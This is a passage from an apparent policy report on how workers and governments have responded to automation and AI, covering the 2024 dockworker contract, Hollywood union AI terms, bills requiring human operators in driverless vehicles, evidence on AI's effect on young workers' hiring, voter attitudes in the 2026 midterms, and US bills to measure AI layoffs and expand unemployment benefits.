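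The strike ended after three days with a tentative deal on wages and an extension of the old contract to 15 January 2025, which left automation for later (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). The wage deal raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years (Fortune, 2025).

Politicians helped the union mainly by declining to stop the strike. President Joe Biden could have asked a court to order the dockworkers back to work for 80 days, as Richard Nixon's government did on the West Coast in 1971. With a presidential election five weeks away, he refused, and his officials pressed the employers to raise their wage offer. In December, while automation was still in dispute, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union, writing that the money saved by machines was not worth the harm to workers. Seven years earlier, he had signed the tax law that made robots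 cheaper for factories to buy. Unlike displaced factory workers, the dockworkers could threaten to strike again, and they were threatening to do so the week before his inauguration.

The two sides settled in January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract. It runs until 30 September 2030 and has these rules on technology:

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
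| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New remotely operated cranes in the container yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane when the terminal is serving ships and lorries at once |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing and job protection, or after arbitration |
| Minor technology that does not reduce staff or hours | Can skip this procedure if both sides agree |

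The ban on full automation is narrow because the contract defines "fully automated" as free of any human interaction. The previous contract already had such a ban. The staffing rule for yard cranes probably matters more. Modern software lets one person supervise several cranes from a screen, but a terminal saves much less by buying such cranes if it has to pay one operator for each. Yard cranes that were already in use are exempt.

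For most other technology, the union can delay an employer but cannot refuse indefinitely. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, and the case must then reach an arbitrator within another 30. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to give a binding decision, so an employer can get one in about seven months plus the time for hearings. If an audit finds that a terminal has introduced technology in breach of these rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may stop work.

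Both sides called the settlement a win. According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted*, it protects existing jobs while creating a framework for semi-automated cranes. That description is fair, since the union did not get the ban on semi-automation it wanted. The contract still slows port automation, and the dockworkers got it, along with a large pay rise, without a new law.

### Writers and actors

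The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. About 11,500 writers took part. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, with about 160,000 members, struck from July to November. Both unions had grievances besides AI, especially over streaming pay. Hardly any of their members could have lost work to generative AI by then.

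The writers' terms protect pay and credit more than they restrict AI. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the guild's eastern branch, explains that AI does not count as a writer, nor its output as literary or source material. If a studio generates a draft with AI and hires someone to improve it, the studio might otherwise pay only for a rewrite, but this rule makes it treat that person as the first writer, with the higher fee and claim to credit that follow. A studio also has to tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it cannot require them to use AI.

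Studios may still generate scripts and ideas with AI, and writers may use it if the studio agrees. A studio can hire fewer writers if AI makes each one faster. The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal, but the contract did not explicitly forbid such training, as LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* notes.

The next negotiations were much calmer. In April 2026 the writers reached a deal within weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and 90% of those who voted approved it, according to the WGA (2026). The new contract keeps the AI terms of 2023 and adds one. If a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The studio does not have to pay the writers or get their consent.

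Health insurance was a bigger concern. The WGA expects the deal to add at least $321 million to its health fund, which had been strained by rising medical costs and a shrinking industry. Writers were losing work by 2026, but the guild attributes this in its summary to the shrinking industry and not to AI. Writers seem to have used most of their bargaining power to protect their insurance.

Actors obtained more. Their 2023 contract dealt with two uses of AI. A digital replica imitates a real actor, while a "synthetic" looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as anyone in particular. The best-known synthetic is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several changes to the old rules:

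| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the studio did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least an actor's minimum day rate, and the repeat fees that a human performance would earn |
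| Casting a synthetic in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | The same, and the synthetic must bring "significant additional value" |
| Licensing performances to outside companies for AI training | No specific duty to notify the union | Notice and discussion |

Studios also may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. This clause may prove more important than the others, because striking actors would lose much of their bargaining power if studios could finish films with replicas.

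SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for a stronger limit on synthetics, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". A studio that cast a synthetic would have paid the union what it would have paid a human actor, so it would have saved nothing on the fee. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources called the idea a nonstarter because the studios were not yet using synthetics.

A studio has to show that a synthetic performer adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The contract does not define significant value. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's fee. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will deter studios.

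That may be true while synthetics are a novelty. If they become far cheaper than actors, a studio could plan for the extra month and accept some risk of damages. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. An online producer who never hires union actors can fill a series with synthetics, and the studios will have to compete with that series for viewers.

### Driverless taxis and lorries

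By October 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Driver unions, led by the Teamsters, want laws that would require a human operator in every such vehicle. Companies could still use their software, but they would lose the main saving from going driverless. If a robotaxi runs 20 hours a day and the operator costs $17 an hour, the rule adds $340 a day to the cost of each car.

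Supporters of requiring a human operator usually argue from both jobs and safety. Evidence can settle the safety argument more easily. If driverless vehicles turn out to crash less than human drivers, the safety case for an operator mostly disappears, but the job case gets stronger because safer vehicles will spread faster and displace more drivers.

Supporters of limits on autonomous lorries in New York argued from both jobs and safety. A 2024 bill would have required a trained operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more. The Teamsters union said the bill would protect hundreds of thousands of jobs in the state (Teamsters (2024)). Its sponsor, Senator Pete Harckham, cited 270,000 jobs in the whole trucking industry but only about 58,300 for drivers of heavy lorries, according to the New York State Senate. The smaller number is a better measure of the jobs directly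 at risk. Harckham also said that lorries needed drivers until the technology was thoroughly tested and free of glitches, which is a reason for a temporary rule.

In Massachusetts, the Teamsters (2025) accused Waymo and its competitors of seeking to get rich by destroying the livelihoods of millions. At a rally for the state's operator bill, a Teamsters official said jobs were not the only issue, because driverless vehicles lack human instinct and common sense. The companies replied that their vehicles reduce the number and severity of collisions, according to the Worcester Business Journal.

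Boston's proposed ordinance was unusually explicit about employment. It would have kept driverless taxis off the streets until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers, and would have required a human operator even after that (Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025)). Reason (2025) had earlier described an advisory committee, with seats for four labour organisations, that would recommend whether to allow the vehicles at all. Both progressive and moderate councillors sponsored the ordinance.

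Minneapolis went furthest with a proposal called Workers Drive Minneapolis, which required a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within reach of the controls at all times. Councillor Robin Wonsley said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers from automation. Hughes (2026) reports in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* that Waymo called it a de facto ban. Hughes thinks jobs were the main motive, and the proposal's name supports this. Waymo was only testing its cars in the city at the time and carried no passengers, so it had not yet displaced any local drivers.

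The Minneapolis City Council passed its robotaxi ordinance on 1 October 2026, but the mayor vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). An attempt to override the veto on 15 October failed, with seven votes in favour and five against, two short of the nine needed. Supporters said they would try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Neighbouring St Paul only authorised a study of driverless vehicles (Pofahl, 2026, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*).

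In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human operator in heavy autonomous lorries. It had support from both parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill the following year. Mayors and governors may be harder to persuade than legislators because they answer for the economy of the whole city or state and do not want to seem hostile to new industries.

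| Place | Measure | Main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Operator in heavy autonomous lorries | Jobs and safety | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| New York | Operator in heavy autonomous lorries | Jobs and safety | Proposed in 2024 |
| Massachusetts | Operator in vehicles carrying goods or passengers | Jobs and safety | In committee in March 2026 |
| Boston | Employment study, then operator in driverless taxis | Jobs | Proposed in 2025 |
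| Minneapolis | Paid monitor in driverless taxis | Jobs and safety | Passed and vetoed in October 2026 |

Unions have done much better at blocking bills than at getting them passed. In the first months of 2026, bills to widen the use of driverless vehicles stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, under pressure from groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation (Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026)). Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* reports that the Teamsters also helped defeat such bills in Minnesota, Missouri and Washington.

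Existing law affects the outcome as much as the union's strength does. Where a state does not yet clearly allow driverless vehicles, the companies need a new law, and the union can block it in a committee or in either chamber. Where the state already allows them, the union needs a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature to restrict them. The Teamsters have slowed the spread of driverless vehicles to new states but have not removed them from places where they already operate.

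Politicians have been readier to act on narrower safety problems. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September 2026 after robotaxis obstructed emergency crews (Trevellyan (2026), *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). A member of Congress had proposed federal standards on the same problem in July (Pho (2026), *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). California adopted rules, due to take effect that month, that require a company's staff to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and move a vehicle within two minutes if asked. An industry lobbyist cited these rules as a reason to reject a stricter bill, according to a newspaper report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Staff can meet these deadlines from a remote office, so the rules make driverless taxis safer without saving many drivers' jobs. They may also weaken the campaign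 for human operators by removing its best safety argument.

### India's refusal

India's national government has made the job argument most directly. In 2017 the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said that India would not allow driverless cars because they would put people out of work, and he repeated this in 2023. He took this position without pressure from a strike or a lost election. India has millions of professional drivers and cheap labour, so driverless cars would threaten many voters' jobs while saving employers relatively little.

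The refusal is a minister's stated policy, so a successor could drop it without repealing a law. India has lost little by it so far, because its crowded and unpredictable roads would make it a difficult early market for driverless cars anyway. The government has not opposed the underlying technology. In June 2026 it removed radio licensing requirements for vehicle radar and for communication between cars, which could help self-driving systems, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*. But Gadkari still treats driving as an important source of work. In November he urged Indian states to adopt rules for ride-hailing companies partly because they would create jobs for disadvantaged people (IANS's *Gadkari urges states to adopt motor vehicle aggregator guidelines* (2026)).

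### Why office workers have less influence

Dockworkers get most of their influence from controlling a bottleneck. They handle nearly all container trade on the East and Gulf coasts, and ships cannot easily go elsewhere. Their strike won a historic pay rise in only three days, while writers, whose studios could fall back on finished scripts and old programmes, needed almost five months. Ride-share drivers have no such control, since passengers can usually find another driver during a strike, which is probably why the drivers turned to city councils.

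Most office workers exposed to AI are in an even weaker position. If an insurer's claims handlers strike for three days, the claims can wait, and if AI can already process most of them, the insurer may not need the handlers back. Their threat to strike therefore loses force just as their jobs become less secure. Actors and dockworkers negotiated while their strike threats were still strong, and used some of their bargaining power to protect the rest. Actors restricted the use of digital replicas during strikes, and dockworkers kept people at the cranes.

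Drivers also have an advantage because driverless vehicles use public roads, so a company may need a permit or a new law before it can start operating them. This gives opponents a chance to object and sometimes to block the plan. An insurer, by contrast, can start using an AI system by buying a subscription, usually without approval from a public body. Some office professions are partial exceptions because of licensing rules. Only a licensed lawyer can represent a client in most courts, and only a licensed doctor can sign many prescriptions. Professional bodies could use such rules to keep a human involved, but the rules would protect the person who signs better than the assistants who prepare the work.

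All the contracts described here also depended on unions that could bargain for a whole coast or industry. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the share is much lower in finance and insurance. The claims handlers would first have to organise, probably against their employer's wishes and possibly while it was already cutting staff.

Workers also find it easier to win limits on AI when the threat to their jobs is visible, though this helps less than their other advantages. Anyone can see that a driver's seat is empty, and actors could campaign against Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character. Software that halves the time it takes to settle an insurance claim is harder to notice because it looks much like any other software.

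These limits cost less to grant because they covered few workers. Extra crane operators add a little to the price of imported goods, and few shoppers will notice. Similar protection for all office workers would raise costs for most large employers, who would fight it much harder. But office workers far outnumber dockworkers, so their best chance of winning limits on AI is probably through elections.

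## Generative AI, jobs and voters, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years later, national statistics showed little sign that generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code) had displaced many American workers, though it had probably closed some office jobs to people in their early twenties. Workers feared much larger job losses than had occurred, and most survey respondents wanted governments to act. But hardly any American voters named AI as the reason for their vote in the November 2026 midterm elections.

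### Few layoffs so far

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with 3.6% when ChatGPT came out. According to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell slightly because the labour force shrank by 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to a million. One economist took the report as a sign of full employment, with few people left to hire, while others were alarmed. Some of those who left the labour force may have given up looking for work, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink it, so the figures are poor evidence that AI displaced workers.

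Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported by Fortune. Chinese imports eliminated at least seven times as many American jobs between 2000 and 2007. The layoffs blamed on AI averaged about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that employers cited AI for 121,401 planned job cuts in the first ten months of 2026. That was about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026). Only 1,265 of the cuts attributed to AI came in October, so the monthly number was not rising steadily.

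Both counts rely on what companies say. A chief executive whose sales are falling may prefer to blame AI, and DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. The counts also miss any company that stops hiring without announcing it.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment is a drop in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

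Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers in June 2026 than if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where people mostly use it to support their own work.

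The 19% gap overstates the number of missing jobs. A graduate who can't find work in software may take a job in a less exposed occupation. This widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other, even though the graduate has a job. In total, the firms employed only about 2% fewer people aged 22 to 25 than in November 2022.

AI is probably responsible for at least part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it. The gap narrows when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records. For these reasons, they don't present it as an estimate of AI's effect. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

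In France, young people have also found fewer openings, but total employment looks unaffected. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

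The fall in departures may explain some of the fall in hiring. A firm with 100 employees that normally loses ten a year has to hire ten to stay the same size. If only seven leave, it needs only seven recruits, and three young applicants miss out even though the firm has cut no jobs.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers hired fewer young people even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the market for young workers was generally weak.

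Cameron reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect job displacement from AI to have a larger impact after 2027 and warn that the full effect may not become apparent until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply and did not recover. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

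### What workers expect

American workers expect far more displacement than has happened. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, which would mean about 32 million of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States losing their jobs to AI by 2028. The same study found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations.

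Most workers are less worried than the average suggests, because a minority with high estimates pulled it up. About half of all workers put the risk below 5% (53% of those who did not use AI at work and 40% of those who did).

Even so, 20% is high relative to the job loss workers normally expect. In 2024 they put the chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. A 20% risk over two years is about 11% a year, so on average workers seem to expect AI to cause almost as much job loss as all causes together in an ordinary year.

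People who used AI at work were more worried than those who didn't, with estimates averaging 25% compared with 18%. Each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among similar people in the same broad occupation. The more worried users were also more likely to use AI to write code or design technology, and less likely to use it for help with writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn from experience how much of their job AI can do.

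The causation could also run the other way, with people using AI more because their work suits it. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, doing office tasks with ChatGPT did not make people feel more at risk, which gives this some support. But those were set tasks, and people may find it more unsettling to watch AI do their own jobs.

Polls also find more worry about society than about people's own jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 Americans by the firm, which works for Democrats:

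| Concern | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| The government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% |
| Young people will find fewer jobs because of AI | 79% |
| AI will eliminate industries faster than new ones appear | 77% |
| AI will drive down wages for people like them | 72% |
| They or a relative will lose a job to AI within a year | 56% |
| They or a relative will lose a job within a year | 52% |

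The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. People seem to become more worried when a question mentions AI. Polls like this one therefore measure unease about AI better than they measure how many people really expect to be out of work.

The same survey asked what the government should do for workers. Creating well-paid jobs was the first choice of 54%, while 17% preferred direct income support and 15% wanted no intervention. Limits on AI were not among the options. In an earlier Blue Rose survey, 57% said AI was moving too fast, but people who think so may not support a particular law.

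Income support may be unpopular partly because people value work for more than the pay. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, with support from Google DeepMind. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if they could have 120% of their salary as a guaranteed income. Money would not make up for these workers losing their jobs. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were also more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. These links were strongest among those who worked for reasons other than money. But distrust of politics may also lead people to expect the worst from AI.

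### How fear affects political demands

Telling people that AI will soon take jobs seems to have little effect on the policies they want. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast.

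Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because that date seemed more believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Readers might take a near-term forecast more seriously now than in early 2024, but the experiment is good evidence that warnings alone don't lead people to demand limits.

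Political messages had a larger effect, but it did not last. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among participants who read no message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Other participants read a statement in which a fictitious politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, or combined the two messages.

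The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. When people chose specific policies, the differences were smaller. All three statements, including the one that praised AI, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. However, readers of the pessimistic statement were clearly more in favour of a tax on robots than readers of the optimistic one.

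Participants could also sign a real petition about AI and automation. In the group without a message, 45% said they were willing to, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed one. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

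Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to act, which would explain why politicians avoid the subject. That conclusion is slightly too broad, because the pessimistic message, which a politician who wanted to restrict AI would use, did not make people less likely to act. It did not mobilise them either, so such a politician had little to gain.

In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues summarise, workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, apparently increasing it, but did not change support for redistribution.

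The results most likely differ because the video told people something new about themselves. Most participants in the other experiments probably already believed that AI would eliminate jobs, so another forecast or speech added little. An accountant who has heard for years that AI threatens office work may still be surprised to watch it prepare a set of accounts. This is consistent with Ladreit's finding that people change their views when they learn why a particular worker lost a job.

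The experiments also measured different responses. Saying that politicians should intervene takes no effort and can mean almost anything, so a single message can easily change people's answers. Choosing a policy requires more thought, and signing a petition takes some effort. A message may therefore change support for intervention by several points without affecting how many people sign a petition.

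If personal experience matters most, demand for limits could grow as workers see AI take over their tasks, even before their employers lay anyone off. A single video is weak evidence for this, since its effect may fade as quickly as that of a speech, whereas people who use AI at work see what it can do every day.

People also want limits on AI for reasons other than fear of losing their own jobs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI, and their occupation did not predict how strongly. Support was higher among older, richer and better-educated people, and among those who saw AI as a high risk. When participants chose between hypothetical proposals, proposals that put safety first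 were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first.

Lundgren and Tallberg take the lack of differences between occupations as a sign that most people share the concern about displacement. But the survey question was only whether AI "requires regulation", and people may want that because of surveillance, fake videos or weapons. The result suggests that many kinds of voters could support a law on AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they would support one designed to protect jobs.

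### Parties have been slow to take up the issue

Politicians are talking about AI and work more often, though still rarely. According to Chueri and Törnberg, speeches on AI made up 1.06% of all speeches in the 33 parliaments in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

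A language model coded the speeches. It agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, so coding errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Parties disagree mostly about whether AI is good or bad for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Among speeches from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80% to 86% described it as an opportunity, though a speech could describe it as both a threat and an opportunity. Job displacement and lost income accounted for 53.1% of what politicians said about threats.

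Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities from AI about equally often. Those who saw a threat generally wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. This division matters because social democratic parties have traditionally represented organised labour and are much larger than the radical left in most countries. Without their support, the radical left will rarely have the votes to restrict AI.

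Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties hesitate because they don't yet know who will gain or lose from AI, and therefore which voters to appeal to. If so, clearer losses would give them a reason to take sides. One successful campaign might also be enough to change their minds, since parties tend to copy what wins elections.

### The 2026 midterm elections

After the November 2026 congressional elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked American voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1%. But Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, should crack down on. Voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

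AI was therefore a minor issue for voters, though the 1% figure probably understates its importance somewhat. A father who worries that his daughter can't find office work might say he voted on the economy, and someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might name the cost of living. But if job losses from AI had been a major issue in their own right, more than 1% would presumably have named AI.

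In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI also ranked low, at 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year.

Many voters had no particular job loss in mind. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared for the careers they were just beginning. Some worried about going into debt to learn a skill that AI would make worthless.

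Mamo admitted that there was not yet a strong set of policies to offer, which left candidates who wanted to campaign on the issue with no obvious promise to make. Rules on AI-related layoffs were one possibility, but Mamo said it would be difficult to enforce them or to tell when automation had caused a job loss.

### Has a backlash begun?

Those who see no backlash yet have the stronger evidence on voting. Few people based their vote on AI or signed petitions about it, and most parties wanted to speed up its adoption. Unemployment was low, and the people most affected were young applicants who could rarely know whether AI was the reason they did not get a job. Young people also vote less than older people.

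The evidence of a backlash comes mostly from public attitudes and local politics. Large majorities were worried about jobs, and the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, though electricity bills and water were also major complaints. In a discussion reported by Mills, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said that AI was only beginning to drive elections.

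On balance, a backlash against AI has begun, but job losses are not yet its main cause, and it has had little effect on national elections. Fear of job losses contributes to it, as do higher bills, distrust of technology companies and a sense that things are changing too fast. A politician who opposes AI can appeal to voters with any of these concerns without promising to protect jobs.

Workers displaced by robots mostly blamed something else, but many people already blame AI for job losses they have not suffered. Employers have encouraged this view. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft and IBM among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs. If such layoffs become common, politicians will not have to persuade many voters that AI is responsible.

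Fear of AI could also fade if the job losses don't happen. The automation scare of the 1960s faded as unemployment fell. But the current fear grew while unemployment was below 5%, so a strong job market may not be enough to end it.

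## Laws and bills prompted by AI job losses, 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted or introduced more than a dozen bills in response to actual or feared job losses from AI, but Congress had passed none of them. Most would count the losses, train workers, pay benefits or tax AI companies, and very few would restrict AI. Voters opposed data centres in dozens of local ballots in November 2026, though mostly for reasons other than jobs.

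### Counting the jobs lost to AI

The two parties have agreed most easily on collecting information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, lists six bills from the year to March 2026 that explicitly address AI's effects on work. Their main aims are better data and more worker training.

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced one of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in the autumn of 2025. According to ESG Dive, a business news site, it would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the broader AI Workforce PREPARE Act that December, with support from both parties. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports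 that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Its sponsors promoted it at a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026.

Both bills require employers to report after a layoff, and the employer judges whether AI played a part in it. Neither bill requires anything beyond reporting, however many layoffs are reported.

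GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If an insurer buys an AI system in January, loses its largest client in March and dismisses 300 claims handlers in June, its managers may not know how many of the 300 would have stayed without the AI. They also have reasons to misstate AI's role. Blaming AI may impress investors, but doing so on a government form may draw attention from politicians and unions. New York State has asked about automation on its layoff notices since March 2025, and hardly any company reported it in the first year.

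A count of layoffs would also miss the young people whom employers never hired. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told the July hearing that the data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She proposed adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. The records would then show which jobs were shrinking, regardless of what employers thought the cause was. That seems better than asking companies to explain their job cuts.

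Other measurement bills require even less of employers. In April 2026, Warner and the Republican Ted Budd introduced a bill under which companies that develop or use AI would voluntarily disclose workforce data (U.S. Senate, 2026). Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a bill that would offer $7 million in prizes over five years for ways to measure which tasks AI can automate, and further prizes for accurate short-term forecasts. The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up a commission, as Congress did in 1964.

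None of these bills would slow AI directly, but they could affect the politics, because an official figure for jobs lost to AI would give newspapers and candidates something to cite every month or quarter. If layoff notices named AI, people would also learn the cause of particular job losses, and learning the cause changed participants' views in Ladreit's experiments.

### Training and unemployment benefits

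Some of the training bills would probably speed up the use of AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit for employers who teach their staff subjects such as machine learning and prompt engineering. The credit would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up a national board to support training. GovAI questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI displaced workers faster than earlier technologies did.

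The most detailed plan for compensation came from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, in October 2026. American states run their own unemployment insurance, and benefits vary widely. Wyden's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks and would raise the weekly amount to

*B = min(M, 0.75 × E / 13)*

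where *E* is what the worker earned in the best quarter of the past year or so, 13 is the number of weeks in a quarter, and *M* is the state's maximum benefit. That maximum could be no lower than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. A claims handler who earned $15,600 in her best quarter, or $1,200 a week, would qualify for $900 a week. If the state's average wage is also $1,200 and it sets the lowest maximum the law allows, she would receive $800. States would have to comply by January 2028.

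These minimums would apply at any unemployment rate. Benefits could last longer in a downturn, up to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A rise from 4.0% to 8.5% would mean more than seven million additional unemployed people. The American rate has reached 8.5% in only four downturns since the 1940s.

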